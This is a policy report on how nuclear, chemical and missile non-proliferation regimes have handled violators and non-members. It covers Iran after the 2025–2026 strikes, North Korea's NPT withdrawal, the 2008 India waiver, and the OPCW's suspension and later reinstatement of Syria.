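Snapback had worked as its designers intended, but Russia and China refused to accept the result. They argue that the mechanism never took effect and that the Council's involvement ended when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 (Mehr News, *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*). The committee that should oversee the sanctions had not met by September 2026, a year after its revival (Arab News, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). That month the two countries vetoed an extension for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions, although 11 Council members voted for it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

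The mechanism therefore removed their veto over restoring the sanctions, but not over the later decisions needed to run them. Two of Iran's most important partners do not recognise the sanctions. Governments that do can still apply them at home, but without a working UN committee to settle disputes or UN experts to trace forbidden shipments.

The Cairo agreement did not last either. Iran cancelled it when the Board demanded information about the country's uranium stockpile in November 2025, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

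### The 2026 war and the referral

In February 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva to advise on verification. On 28 February, two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The heaviest fighting eased in April. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as one possible method. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. These dates come from the agency's November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak condensed and published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

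Throughout this period, the Board held off referring Iran to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, says the Board gave Iran more time at four meetings after June 2025, but saw no improvement. The Board made the referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. One member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

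In 2006 the Council issued a binding demand less than six months after the referral. This time it met on 27 October and heard Grossi ask Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. The Council would find it hard to penalise Iran much further anyway, since the old sanctions had already returned on paper.

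### What inspectors lost sight of

Before the June 2025 strikes, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The agency estimates that Iran then held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, so the figure was reliable when they left.

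The IAEA's measure for a single bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. By November 2026 inspectors had not checked the stockpile for 17 months and could not say where it was.

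Inspectors also know little about Iran's ability to enrich its uranium. They have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges since February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three other enrichment plants, but the agency is increasingly concerned about a fourth, at Isfahan (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing began. No inspector has seen it. Diplomats suspect that it lies in a tunnel complex where Iran also stored its uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance, but not what the vehicles are carrying.

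None of this proves that Iran has diverted material. The agency can't tell whether the uranium is under rubble, is in the tunnels where inspectors last recorded it, or has been secretly moved to another site.

### Did the attacks make inspection impossible?

Iran says the strikes justified suspending its safeguards obligations. Reza Najafi, its ambassador to the IAEA, told the Board on the day of the referral that they had made safe access "materially impossible" (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). He relied on two rules of treaty law that allow a state to suspend an obligation when events make it impossible to perform or fundamentally change the circumstances. He pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. He also objected that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material, and that the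 Board had closed its file on Iran's past work in 2015. Grossi answered the point about the closed file in October, saying that the recent resolutions concerned possible undeclared material the agency had identified since 2015.

The Western governments replied that the agency sees no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away and could return at short notice. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) added on behalf of all four that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. An American diplomat told the Security Council that inspectors had worked throughout the war in Ukraine, a worse and more constant war zone. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Ukraine wants the inspectors there and has no stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium that an attacker would look for.

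Iran's claim that inspections were impossible is most convincing for the bombed sites and much less so elsewhere. The June 2025 strikes left 13 declared facilities unaffected, and Iran admitted inspectors to some of them in the following months. After February 2026 it let them into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Yet Bushehr was itself attacked that spring, and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor was damaged. If inspectors could work there in June 2026, it is hard to see why they could not visit a small research reactor in Tehran.

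Iran could meet some of the agency's requests without a visit to a damaged building. It owes the agency a written report on the affected facilities and their nuclear material. The agency even offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant in Tehran, at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran provided neither the report nor the access. Najafi's assurance that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations is also hard to reconcile with the law of July 2025.

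Iran has a stronger argument about security. An attacker would want to know where the surviving uranium is, and two of the countries pressing for or supporting inspections had bombed Iran twice. The IAEA can promise to keep information confidential, and Grossi did so in November after the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information on the programme. But he can't promise that Iran won't be attacked a third time. Iran seems to be refusing out of fear, as a bargaining tactic or to hide something, and the evidence doesn't distinguish between these motives.

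### Inspection after force

Force led to very thorough inspection in Iraq and nearly ended it in Iran, mainly because of how much leverage outside powers had afterwards rather than the bombing itself. In 1991 the coalition had defeated the Iraqi army, could attach inspections to the ceasefire and had an embargo that the Council would lift only in exchange for disarmament. The strikes on Iran left its government in power and came with no agreed terms for inspectors to return, and the Council was too divided to impose any. Whether the damage to Iran's plants was worth the loss of inspectors' knowledge of the programme depends on how long the strikes delayed it, which a later section discusses.

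The strikes also changed the incentive to cooperate for a government in Iran's position. In the model by Lippitz and Strait, a state has less reason to comply if it expects to be punished whether or not it complies. Iran was not innocent in June 2025, but it was admitting inspectors almost every day and had another round of talks with the United States scheduled. If other governments conclude that inspections will not protect them from attack, and may help an attacker find targets, they will be slower to let inspectors in.

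In November 2026 the two sides disagreed about who should move first. Iran, Russia and China declared that full inspections could resume only after the hostilities and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against another attack, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The Western powers wanted immediate access and accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In a report quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, Grossi proposed "incremental steps" as a compromise, including a revised version of the Cairo agreement. The IAEA can work out the procedures for inspections, but only Washington and Israel can offer the guarantee Iran wants. The day before the report appeared, Trump suggested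 that he no longer needed a deal.

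## What happens to states that leave or never join?

Iran has stayed in the NPT throughout its dispute with the IAEA, so other governments can still hold it to its safeguards agreement. They have less leverage over a state that has left the treaty or never joined. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, did not breach it by building nuclear weapons. Unless the Security Council acts, governments have to rely on offering or withholding benefits to influence states outside the treaty.

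### The right to leave

Under the general rules quoted in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a state can leave a treaty only if the treaty's terms permit it or all the members agree. A treaty with no exit clause usually allows no exit. Article X of the NPT permits withdrawal on three months' notice. This is short, since roughly seven in ten of the agreements in a sample of 86 that Finke cites required four months or more.

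Kirgis (2003) notes in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that Article X does not require a departing member's claims about "extraordinary events" to be objectively true, though international law arguably requires the member to make them in good faith.

Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, conclude from the history of Article X, the treaty's withdrawal clause, that the Security Council can delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it. The drafters took most of the wording from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground, then added a duty to notify the Council and give reasons. Brazil complained during the negotiations that these additions would limit the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed that they would, but justified them by the Council's responsibility for international peace. The Council does have the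 power Bunn and Rhinelander describe, but it comes from the UN Charter and would exist without Article X. The clause adds a warning period and a written explanation, which are of little use if a permanent member doesn't want the Council to act.

### North Korea's path out

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in 1992. Discrepancies in its first declaration suggested that it had undeclared plutonium. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, according to the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. Bunn and Rhinelander report that most Security Council members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no weapons. China objected,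 so the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors.

After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. It then let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. In May 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon so hastily that the IAEA could no longer work out how much plutonium the reactor had made. The agency's Board cut off most technical aid, and three days later North Korea left the agency. The United States was preparing for an attack on the site when former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang and found North Korean leader Kim Il Sung willing to negotiate.

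Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and reprocessing plant and promised to dismantle them eventually. The United States agreed to arrange two modern power reactors less suited to making weapons material, and to supply fuel oil in the meantime. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years. The freeze stopped plutonium production there, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors it had been building.

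Both sides put off the harder parts of the bargain. The first power reactor was due in 2003, but builders poured its first concrete only in August 2002. North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities before it could receive the main nuclear components. The agency estimated that the necessary checks would take three to four years, but North Korea refused even to discuss a programme for them.

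In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. The consortium building reactors in North Korea stopped delivering oil to the country. North Korea restarted its frozen facilities, expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the NPT the next day. In its statement, it denied any intention of making nuclear weapons (PBS, 2003).

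China again opposed a response from the Security Council, which expressed "concern" in April and took no action on the withdrawal. The Council first imposed sanctions on 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. Another bargain followed, and in July 2007 inspectors confirmed that Yongbyon had shut down. They left for good in April 2009, when North Korea ended all cooperation. By 2017 the Council had passed ten sanctions resolutions. SIPRI lists coal, iron, lead and seafood among the exports it banned that year, so the sanctions by then went far beyond weapons. (A later section covers the fate of the UN experts who monitored them.)

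North Korea has tested six nuclear devices and probably has dozens of warheads, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*. In September 2026 its vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that its nuclear status was permanent (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026). The sanctions plainly failed to reverse the programme, but they began after the first test, so their failure doesn't show whether a penalty in 1993 or 2003 would have prevented it. The Agreed Framework did more to slow the programme than anything the Security Council did, even if North Korea was cheating for some of that time.

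### Has North Korea left?

North Korea argued that it had only one day of notice left to serve, because it had suspended its 1993 notice on the last day. Japan still considered North Korea bound in April 2003, VOA reported, because North Korea had not followed the proper procedure. Kirgis doubts that a short notice makes a withdrawal invalid. Article X words the notice period as a promise, so a state that breaks that promise might owe compensation but still have left the treaty. The dispute over dates matters less now, since three months had passed by April 2003 by any count. Bunn and Rhinelander suggest that North Korea also failed to give reasons, although its public statement did complain of American threats.

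The NPT's members have avoided settling whether North Korea is still one of them. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes how officials at treaty conferences kept North Korea's nameplate behind the chair's desk, because displaying it would have implied that the country was still a member and discarding it would have implied that it had left. The Security Council has been no clearer. In 2009 it demanded both that North Korea retract its withdrawal and that it "return" to the treaty, according to *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*.

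North Korea's safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its NPT membership, so the IAEA's legal right to inspect depends on whether the country has left the treaty. In practice, North Korea keeps inspectors out either way. The ambiguity does let other governments avoid approving the exit. The 2010 NPT conference declared that North Korea could not have the status of a nuclear-weapon state "in any case" (United Nations, 2010). China still backs the treaty in public, and its embassy in Seoul restated that support in late 2026 in reply to questions about North Korea (Kim, 2026, *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*).

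### Making leavers answer for earlier breaches

Article X leaves a loophole because a state can import nuclear technology as a member, break the rules in secret and withdraw when inspectors catch it. In 2004 France proposed that a state that withdraws should remain responsible for its earlier violations and return what it had imported. Germany wanted to bar any state already in breach from withdrawing.

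Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left, put forward a more detailed plan in 2020, which Ford summarises. The Security Council would pass a binding resolution before the next case arose. If the IAEA had already found a state in breach, its notice of withdrawal would automatically count as a threat to international peace, and safeguards on its most sensitive plants would continue permanently. The advantage is that the permanent members would agree on the rule before they knew which friendly states it would affect, but they could still veto the penalties later.

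Governments have adopted only the mildest of these ideas. In Resolution 1887, the UN Security Council (2009) affirmed that a state that withdraws remains responsible for its earlier violations, and promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It only encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back their equipment and material. Such a right would have made little difference to North Korea, which copied its Yongbyon reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it from its own mines. It would matter more to a country that relies on imported reactors and fuel.

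Ford, a former American official, blames the lack of progress on several groups of countries. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey may want to keep the option of leaving. Many developing countries see the treaty as unfair and won't make it harder to leave while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. Ford also accuses Russia and China of tolerating proliferation that mainly threatens the United States and its allies. China's conduct in 1993 and 2003 fits that accusation, but both countries voted for all ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea.

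Ford concedes that a country facing conquest might have a good reason to leave. He cites the International Court of Justice, which said in 1996 that it could not reach a definite conclusion on whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. Ford mistakenly believes the Court accepted that even this would be lawful. His concession is still sensible, and a blanket ban on withdrawal would be hard to defend for that reason.

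Iran could soon leave the NPT. In March 2026 a member of its parliament announced a bill to do so, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). Its supporters argue that membership did not protect Iran's inspected facilities from attack. "The NPT has brought us no benefit," said Ebrahim Rezaei, a parliamentary spokesman quoted in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. In November the chair of the parliament's security committee told the Fars news agency that members would pass such a bill quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave.

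The other members have no agreed response. Their NPT review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document. The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran refused to accept, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

### India's isolation and the 2008 waiver

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group required every state except the five recognised nuclear powers to put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards before it could receive major nuclear exports. India refused because it would have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors.

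The boycott hurt India's power industry. By 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity because uranium was short. But India kept its weapons programme and tested again in 1998.

The United States, which wanted closer relations with India, proposed an exception in 2005. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted it by consensus on 6 September 2008, allowing its members to sell to India's civilian facilities if these were under IAEA safeguards. India agreed to separate its civilian and military plants, accept a version of the Additional Protocol and continue its testing moratorium. It also agreed to align its export controls with the group's, as set out in the group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008).

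When the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver in 2008, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh welcomed the end of his country's "decades long isolation" and called its non-proliferation record impeccable (Singh (2008), *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The practical case for the waiver is that 34 years of exclusion had neither disarmed India nor brought it into the NPT. In return, India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, and between 2016 and 2018 it joined the other three supplier groups.

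The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision to allow civil nuclear trade with India "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". India could now use imported uranium in its power stations and save its own for bombs, while opening only some of its reactors to inspectors. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call India's commitment not to test shallow, since it had already stopped testing in 1998 and so gave up little.

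The peace organisation WILPF went further and said that the waiver violated the NPT's rules. That is doubtful, because the treaty requires safeguards on what a supplier exports, not on everything the buyer owns. But the waiver did contradict the stated policy of the governments that approved it, all of which belonged to the treaty. In 2010 the NPT conference reaffirmed that new supply deals should require safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear activities and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

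On balance, the waiver brought India closer to the export-control rules but did not move it toward disarmament. Outside estimates of its arsenal have more than doubled since 2008. Critics feared that other states would learn to hold out for similar terms, but no NPT member has left to seek them, and India's 34-year wait is unlikely to attract others. The suppliers also kept some limits. In 2011 India was already protesting that they might deny it enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011). China has since blocked India's bid to join the group.

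### Pakistan and Israel

Pakistan asked for the same exception and did not get it. One reason was that A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, had run a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The United States eased penalties on Pakistan when it needed Pakistan's help and tightened them when it did not. It cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme and restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. It stopped aid again in 1990, once Soviet troops had left. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 in response to India's tests and faced new sanctions, most of which the United States dropped after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pakistan could also turn to China. Ford cites two American nuclear weapons scientists who say that China gave Pakistani scientists information on a bomb design in the 1980s. China later built power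 reactors in Pakistan despite joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, arguing that it had agreed to supply them before it joined.

Since reaching an understanding with Israel in 1969, the United States has not pressed it to join the NPT, and Israel has neither declared its nuclear weapons nor openly tested one. The suppliers' rules still prevent Israel from buying power reactors, but it has faced no sanctions comparable to those on Pakistan. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement at an NPT conference over a plan for talks on ridding the Middle East of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Arab governments had long sought such talks as a way to press Israel.

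All three countries rejected the NPT and built nuclear weapons. They have been treated differently more because of how useful they are to powerful states than because of anything in the treaty. This makes it harder to persuade other governments that the rules are impartial.

### Trade measures in the chemical convention

The CWC penalizes states that stay out by restricting their chemical trade with members. Since it took effect on 29 April 1997, it has barred members from selling Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. Since 29 April 2000, it has also barred them from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Members may still export these to a non-member if the buyer's government certifies the quantity, end user and purpose, and promises that no one will resell them. The convention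 required members to consider stricter measures after five years, but they have never agreed to ban Schedule 3 exports to non-members.

These rules apply without a finding of non-compliance or a Security Council vote. Each member enforces them through its own customs and export laws, so a non-member's patron on the Council can't veto them.

The effect of the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions on membership is harder to establish, and Revill and colleagues do not measure it. Some of the best evidence comes from the United States, where the chemical industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. But the industry had other reasons to support it, including wanting to separate its business from chemical weapons. Most states with large chemical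 industries joined before the ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members began, perhaps to avoid it, but they might have joined anyway.

Trade restrictions have not persuaded the remaining states to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Israel has not ratified it despite having a substantial chemical industry. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and North Korea has little legal trade to lose. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of an American attack, 13 years after the ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members began.

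Taiwan has a large chemical industry and has offered to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules, but it can't join because China claims it and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The OPCW does not inspect its plants, and members that treat it as a non-member must apply the trade restrictions to it. The restrictions therefore penalise Taiwan for something it cannot change. A ban on Schedule 3 trade would hurt it much more, which is a good argument for keeping the end-use certificates instead.

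### China and the missile guidelines

Seven industrial democracies created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its strictest guidelines apply to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China had no part in writing them and was selling missiles abroad. But its state-owned rocket companies wanted to launch foreign communications satellites, many of which were American or contained American parts. Each of those satellites needed a US export licence to reach a Chinese launch site.

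In 1991 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies for missile transfers to Pakistan and held up satellite licences. By February 1992 China had promised in writing to follow the guidelines, and the United States lifted the sanctions the next month. In August 1993 the United States concluded that Chinese companies had again supplied Pakistan, and it reimposed sanctions. In October 1994 China agreed to stop exporting ground-to-ground missiles that were inherently capable of the regime's range and payload. This closed a loophole that let a seller avoid the range limit by advertising a missile with a heavier warhead and a shorter range.

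The same kind of exchange took place in November 2000. China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and the United States agreed to resume processing launch licences. Within a year, the United States had sanctioned another Chinese company and stopped processing the licences again. China published its own missile export controls in 2002, with a control list similar to the regime's. It applied to join the regime in 2004, but the members did not admit it because they doubted its enforcement of those controls.

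China therefore changed its formal commitments substantially, but its exports only partly. It largely stopped selling complete long-range missiles, but Ford reports that it has continued to permit technology transfers to Iran's missile programme. The licences were probably useful because China could earn them back within months by changing what it sold, without giving up any of its own missiles. China also wanted better relations with Washington in those years, so the licences were not the only reason for the change. They became much less useful as an incentive after 1999, when Congress tightened the rules on satellite exports and Chinese companies could no longer expect approval even if they behaved well.

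### Which pressures brought outsiders closer?

Denying specific trade worked best on governments that wanted it and could get it back through limited changes, without giving up anything they considered vital. China could stop selling certain missiles and still defend itself. A country with a chemical industry and no chemical weapons had little reason to stay outside the CWC. India made its concessions only after the suppliers stopped insisting that it open its weapons plants.

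Pressure on governments to give up their main deterrent has mostly isolated them. North Korea accepted a freeze when it expected reactors and oil in return, but ten rounds of sanctions did not make it disarm. American penalties made Pakistan's programme more expensive and pushed it further towards China. Israel has given up some civilian trade and kept its weapons.

Some nuclear holdouts later joined the NPT, including South Africa in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. All three had faced restrictions on nuclear trade for years, but they joined only after their security or domestic politics had changed. South Africa's war in Angola had ended, and its government was preparing to give up white minority rule. Argentina and Brazil had replaced military governments with civilian ones and begun inspecting each other's nuclear plants. Trade restrictions had not persuaded earlier leaders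 to join, though they may have made joining more attractive to their successors.

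## How have the chemical and biological treaties treated members that break them?

The chemical and biological conventions each ban a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical one has inspectors and a procedure for penalising members. Members have used that procedure once, against Syria. They have imposed no formal penalty on Russia, despite allegations that it poisoned people abroad and used gas in Ukraine. The Soviet Union went unpunished for the largest known breach of the biological convention.

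### How members can challenge each other

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask it for an explanation, and the other must reply within ten days. The first member can also send the question through the OPCW's Executive Council. If the answer is inadequate, it can ask for a group of experts to examine the evidence, and then for a special session of the Council. These steps do not oblige the accused state to admit inspectors.

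Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. As with snapback, the action goes ahead unless members vote to stop it, so a few friendly governments can't block it. The inspected state is allowed to hide secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must try to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

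OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member has requested a challenge inspection, or a formal investigation of alleged use, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never requested an inspection. One reason to hold back is that an accuser must justify its request with information that may expose its spies. Another is that inspectors will find nothing if the accused state moves its material in time, and the accuser will look foolish.

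Many governments have also failed to prepare for inspections. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies. Members have instead asked the OPCW for less formal missions, including in Britain, Germany, Malaysia and Ukraine. These missions can identify a poison used on a victim's territory, but they give inspectors no access to the suspected attacker's laboratories.

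Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can suspend a state's rights only after it has missed a deadline from the Council to correct the problem. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) explains that Council decisions need the support of two-thirds of all its members, while the Conference tries for consensus and, if that fails, needs two-thirds of those voting. No state has a veto in either body, so a powerful ally can protect a violator from suspension only by persuading enough other governments.

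Most failures to comply never reach this stage. At the end of 1999 almost a third of members' initial declarations were still missing, and the United States was late with both its national legislation and its industry declaration. The OPCW sent staff to help, and in 2003 it adopted a plan that gave members two years to put the necessary laws and offices in place. The deadline was too optimistic, and 97 members still lacked some of the required measures in 2013. But Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks the cooperative approach succeeded over the longer term and that the system worked well until the chemical attacks in Syria.

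### Syria joins and keeps some of its weapons

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a district outside Damascus. They killed roughly 1,400 people, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Syria had not joined the chemical convention. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to join the convention and surrender its chemical weapons. The Security Council endorsed the plan on 27 September, and the convention took effect for Syria on 14 October, according to TASS.

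Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships had taken them out of the country by mid-2014, during a war, and other members destroyed them. The OPCW has confirmed the destruction of all the chemicals removed that year and of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. No other unwilling government has been disarmed on this scale under the convention.

But Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts began asking about its gaps in 2014 and never got satisfactory answers from President Bashar al-Assad's government. Chemical attacks also continued. In April 2020 an OPCW team set up to identify attackers found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah twice in March 2017, and chlorine on its hospital once. Syria and Russia denied such accusations.

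The sarin finding implied a second breach. Syria was supposed to have surrendered all its sarin in 2014, so to use any in 2017 it must have hidden some or made more, as al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out. Chlorine is harder to control because water companies and factories everywhere use it, and it is on none of the convention's Schedules. It still counts as a chemical weapon when someone uses it to poison people, because the convention's ban depends on what a chemical is used for, not on whether it is listed.

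In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything connected with the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any remaining weapons and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these things, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*).

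Syria lost its votes in the Conference and the Council, and could no longer stand for the Council or hold office in the organisation. It could still attend meetings and circulate documents, and all its obligations continued. No member had received such a penalty before, according to the Associated Press (2026). Russia, China and Iran voted against the penalty. Arms Control Today's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reported that Russia complained that the investigators had exceeded their mandate and that Western governments were using the OPCW as a political tool.

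### What the suspension achieved

The suspension did not make Assad cooperate. By September 2021, al-bab was reporting that his government had become more obstructive. In 2023 the members agreed to prevent sales and transfers of dual-use chemical items to Syria, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Note to Syrian rebels* (2024). Syria still did not make a full declaration.

The chemical attacks may have continued almost until Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. Mohammad Katoub, the new government's envoy to the OPCW, dates the last documented one to 5 December, according to Ammon News' *Assad's Chemical Weapons Remnants Threaten Civilians at Over 100 Sites in Syria*. Katoub represents Assad's opponents, so that date deserves some caution. But losing its OPCW voting rights was too light a penalty to change much for a government fighting for survival, and i24NEWS's *OPCW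 restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reasonably describes the measure as largely symbolic.

Syria began cooperating under its new government. In March 2025 its foreign minister, Asaad al-Shibani, promised to dismantle whatever remained of the chemical weapons programme, as Arms Control Today's *Syria Promises to Dismantle Chemical Weapons Program* reported. Over the following year inspectors visited 20 locations and interviewed experts from the old programme. Syrian officials also gave them 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents, according to the OPCW.

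Under Assad, Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 sites, but the OPCW later suspected that more than 100 others existed. Rozei (2025) reports in *OPCW Says More Than 100 Chemical Sites Remain in Syria* that the estimate drew partly on Syria's 2013 declaration and the work of OPCW experts who had spent years questioning it.

In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. Some of the bombs matched those dropped on Ltamenah and on Khan Shaykhun, where a sarin attack killed dozens of people in April 2017. The rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. The inspectors had been right to distrust the original declaration, but they could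 not prove it until the government changed.

On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, although Syria had not completed all the measures demanded in 2020, as members had required in 2021. Abdulghany notes that 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open on 29 June. In November 2025 the Conference had allowed the Council to decide on the basis of progress. *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (OPCW, 2025) states that the decision created no precedent.

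Relaxing the condition was probably right. Otherwise members would have kept penalising the new government, which was opening sites, for the secrecy of the one it had overthrown, and nobody knows how long it will take to trace everything Assad's officials hid. But a future violator may expect similar flexibility, whatever the decision says about precedents.

In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. The bombs were empty, so they posed limited immediate danger. At the Security Council in September, Syria's representative complained that Israeli attacks had interrupted the work and forced inspectors to cancel visits, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Russia welcomed the progress but accused the OPCW of causing the earlier delays by dragging out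 the case to put pressure on Syria, which is hard to accept given the May discovery. In early November inspectors found more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported.

The suspension may have encouraged the new government slightly by giving it something to regain. But it also wanted foreign money, an end to sanctions and better relations with the West. The day before the Council restored Syria's votes, the United States announced that it would remove the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, which was worth far more to the government than the votes.

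Syria's membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention probably mattered more than the penalty for violating it. The new government inherited the old one's obligations, so inspectors could return without a new treaty. They also had more than ten years of unanswered questions to guide their search.

### Poisoning allegations against Russia

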